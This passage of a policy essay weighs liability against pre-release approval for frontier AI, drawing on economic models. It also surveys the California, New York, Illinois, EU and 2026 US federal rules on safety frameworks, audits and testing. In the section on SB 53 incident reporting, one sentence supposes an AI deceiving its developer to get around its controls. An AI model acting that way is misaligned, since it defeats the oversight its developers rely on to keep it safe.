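Suppose the developer in the example puts the chance of danger at 0.5 percent and would release the system to everyone, while society puts the chance at 10 percent. If the developer is right, limiting the first release to 25,000 people costs society about 1 million, mostly because half of the trials reveal nothing and the system then stays off the market. If society is right, the limit saves about 8.3 million. The limit does better than an immediate full release whenever the true chance of danger is above 1.5 percent, so the regulator's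 estimate could be more than six times too high and the limit would still be worthwhile.

That conclusion depends on the harm being large compared with the benefit. If the harm were 15 per user instead of 100, a 10 percent chance of danger would mean an expected harm of only 1.5 per user, and a fairly small overestimate of the danger could keep a good product from the public. Officials may also be too cautious, because people blame them more readily for disasters than for useful products that never appeared. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that officials may be too lenient if the industry influences them.

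They also accept that damages work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risks. A regulator could ask a developer for the evidence behind its confidence, to find out whether their disagreement reflects the developer's knowledge or wishful thinking. In the model this would achieve nothing, because the two sides simply hold different views. In practice, the evidence might change the regulator's mind, and the regulator would also learn something if the developer had none.

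### When liability or approval discourages useful products

Requiring approval can do harm even if the regulator's beliefs are correct. In Henry and colleagues' model, the regulator decides how much evidence a firm needs before it can launch, but the firm pays for the tests and decides when to give up. Suppose meeting the standard would cost a firm 6, and the launch would earn it 5 but be worth 50 to society. The firm would drop the product. If a weaker standard cost only 4 to meet, the firm would launch, perhaps with slightly more risk.

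Henry and colleagues conclude that when a product would greatly benefit people other than its maker, regulators should make it easier to launch and keep on the market than would otherwise be ideal. They argue for lenient liability for the same reason.

When others would gain little from a product, a firm that isn't liable for harm will instead keep testing an unpromising one for too long, hoping that a run of lucky results will win approval. The regulator can then set the ideal standards for launch and withdrawal, and use liability only to make firms give up on bad products sooner. If others would gain nothing, full liability produces the best outcome without requiring approval.

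These conclusions assume that firms can pay damages and that firms and regulators share the same beliefs. If an AI developer has a low liability cap and is overconfident about its model's safety, liability would do less to deter it from releasing products, good or bad. That makes approval more important, but it also means the regulator has to watch for developers that repeat tests until their model passes by chance.

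Approval for AI would also raise the question of whether an approved developer should still have to pay for harm. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval shielded the maker of a medical device from state lawsuits, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that it did not shield a drug maker. In the model, shielding an approved developer makes sense only if the benefit to others is large enough.

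Approval processes also vary greatly in strictness. Henry and colleagues report that a new drug takes an average of 12 years from preclinical testing to approval, while Boeing's 737 MAX received certification 394 days after its first flight. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to the industry, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft.

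Henry and colleagues see this leniency as consistent with their theory, because air travel brings moderate benefits to others. The two 737 MAX crashes suggest a less favorable reading. A regulator that relies on a company's own judgment can approve a product that is less safe than the company believes. An AI regulator with few experts of its own would also be tempted to rely on developers' judgment.

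### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and using outside evaluators.

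By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally.

The law doesn't specify any test or how much evidence is enough. A developer that thinks its models are safe can write a framework with few tests and lenient thresholds, and comply by following that framework. The definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, so an optimistic developer can also judge that fewer risks qualify. Developers may not make false or misleading statements about these risks, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

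Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face injured no one, so a similar incident would probably count only if the AI had deceived its developer to get around its controls and the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

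New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it requires large developers to publish, implement and follow safety frameworks. They must report incidents within 72 hours, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework requirement also starts in 2028, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the audit as starting that year.

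According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. WSGR Data Advisor adds that the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.

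What the audit covers matters more than these safeguards. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. An auditor can therefore find that a developer skipped tests it had promised, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether those tests were enough. The auditor's report must include recommendations, which could press a developer to do more.

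MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only attorneys general can enforce the three laws, that victims can't sue under them, and that audit requirements were dropped from the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the focus on transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A list of required tests could be out of date within months, but a law could require tests that reflect the current state of the art without listing them, as the EU's does.

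### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the tests. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

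This duty applies even if a developer is confident that its model is safe. But the Act does not set a level of evidence that a model must reach. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, asks developers to use independent outside evaluators in most cases and to send the Commission a safety report before release. It lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable for launch. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, although it can restrict or recall one later.

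Guerreiro and colleagues compare their two-stage policy to the regulatory sandboxes and real-world trials in a different part of the Act. The resemblance is limited because sandboxes are voluntary and the trial provisions cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not general-purpose models as such.

### Approval without an approval law

No US federal law requires AI models to be approved before release, but the government began to influence releases directly in 2026. An executive order of June 2 asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The chief source for what followed is 高's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026). It says that early access lasts up to 30 days, the order rules out mandatory licensing, and the framework does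 not cover models with downloadable weights.

Yet according to the same report, an export-control directive in mid-June forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House saw a security risk.

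A limited release with official approval resembles the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, but they assume that everyone knows the rules. The government finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers who don't know what evidence will satisfy officials can't plan tests to provide it. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials are acting on test results or on politics.

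A group of senators has been drafting a law that would make the power to block releases explicit. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

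Developers disagree about approval as well. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves. So at least one developer is asking for stricter rules than the government has adopted, which suggests that regulators are not always more cautious than developers.

### What each duty would change

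The next table separates the duties that these laws and proposals combine.

| | Follow a published safety plan | Test to an outside standard | Independent audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | No | Yearly from 2028, of compliance with the framework rules | No |
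| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A plan, under the voluntary code | Yes, state-of-the-art methods | Outside evaluators, under the voluntary code | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Voluntary early access for the government | No | Not formally |
| Draft Senate bill | Not known | Under negotiation | Not known | Government could block a release |

The developer who puts the chance of danger at 1 percent shows how much the differences matter. Suppose again that society puts that chance at 10 percent and that the cap is 10.

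| Duty | Evidence at launch (nats) | Expected harm per launch, by society's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan and follow it | 2.2 | 12 |
| Publish a plan, follow it and undergo an audit of compliance | 2.2 | 12 |
| Run tests that provide at least 3 nats | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Satisfy a regulator that applies society's prior and threshold | 9.3 | 0.01 |

Publishing a testing plan doesn't change what a developer does unless criticism leads it to promise more. An audit makes it harder for a developer to promise 2.2 nats of evidence and collect fewer, so it matters most for developers that would otherwise break their word, but it doesn't correct a sincere mistake about a model's safety. A required minimum amount of testing helps if it exceeds what the developer would have chosen, but a developer with a prior of 10 percent would already collect more than 3 nats.

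Requiring approval has a much stronger effect than lowering the penalty because the developer would lose its whole profit of 1 if it couldn't launch. That would pay for 100 nats of testing, while a waiver is worth only about the cost of one. Collecting the 9.3 nats would take about 9 percent of the profit, so the developer would run the tests even though it considered most of them unnecessary. Its confidence makes it more willing to pay for them, because it expects the model to pass.

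The regulator would then need to judge whether the 9.3 nats of claimed evidence were real, which requires expertise that a court or an insurer would also need. It would have to do this before every release, while the developer lost sales. A 30-day review would cost a developer with strong rivals about $4 billion, based on the earlier estimate of nearly $1 billion a week. The developer would lose much less if the same review also delayed its rivals' models.
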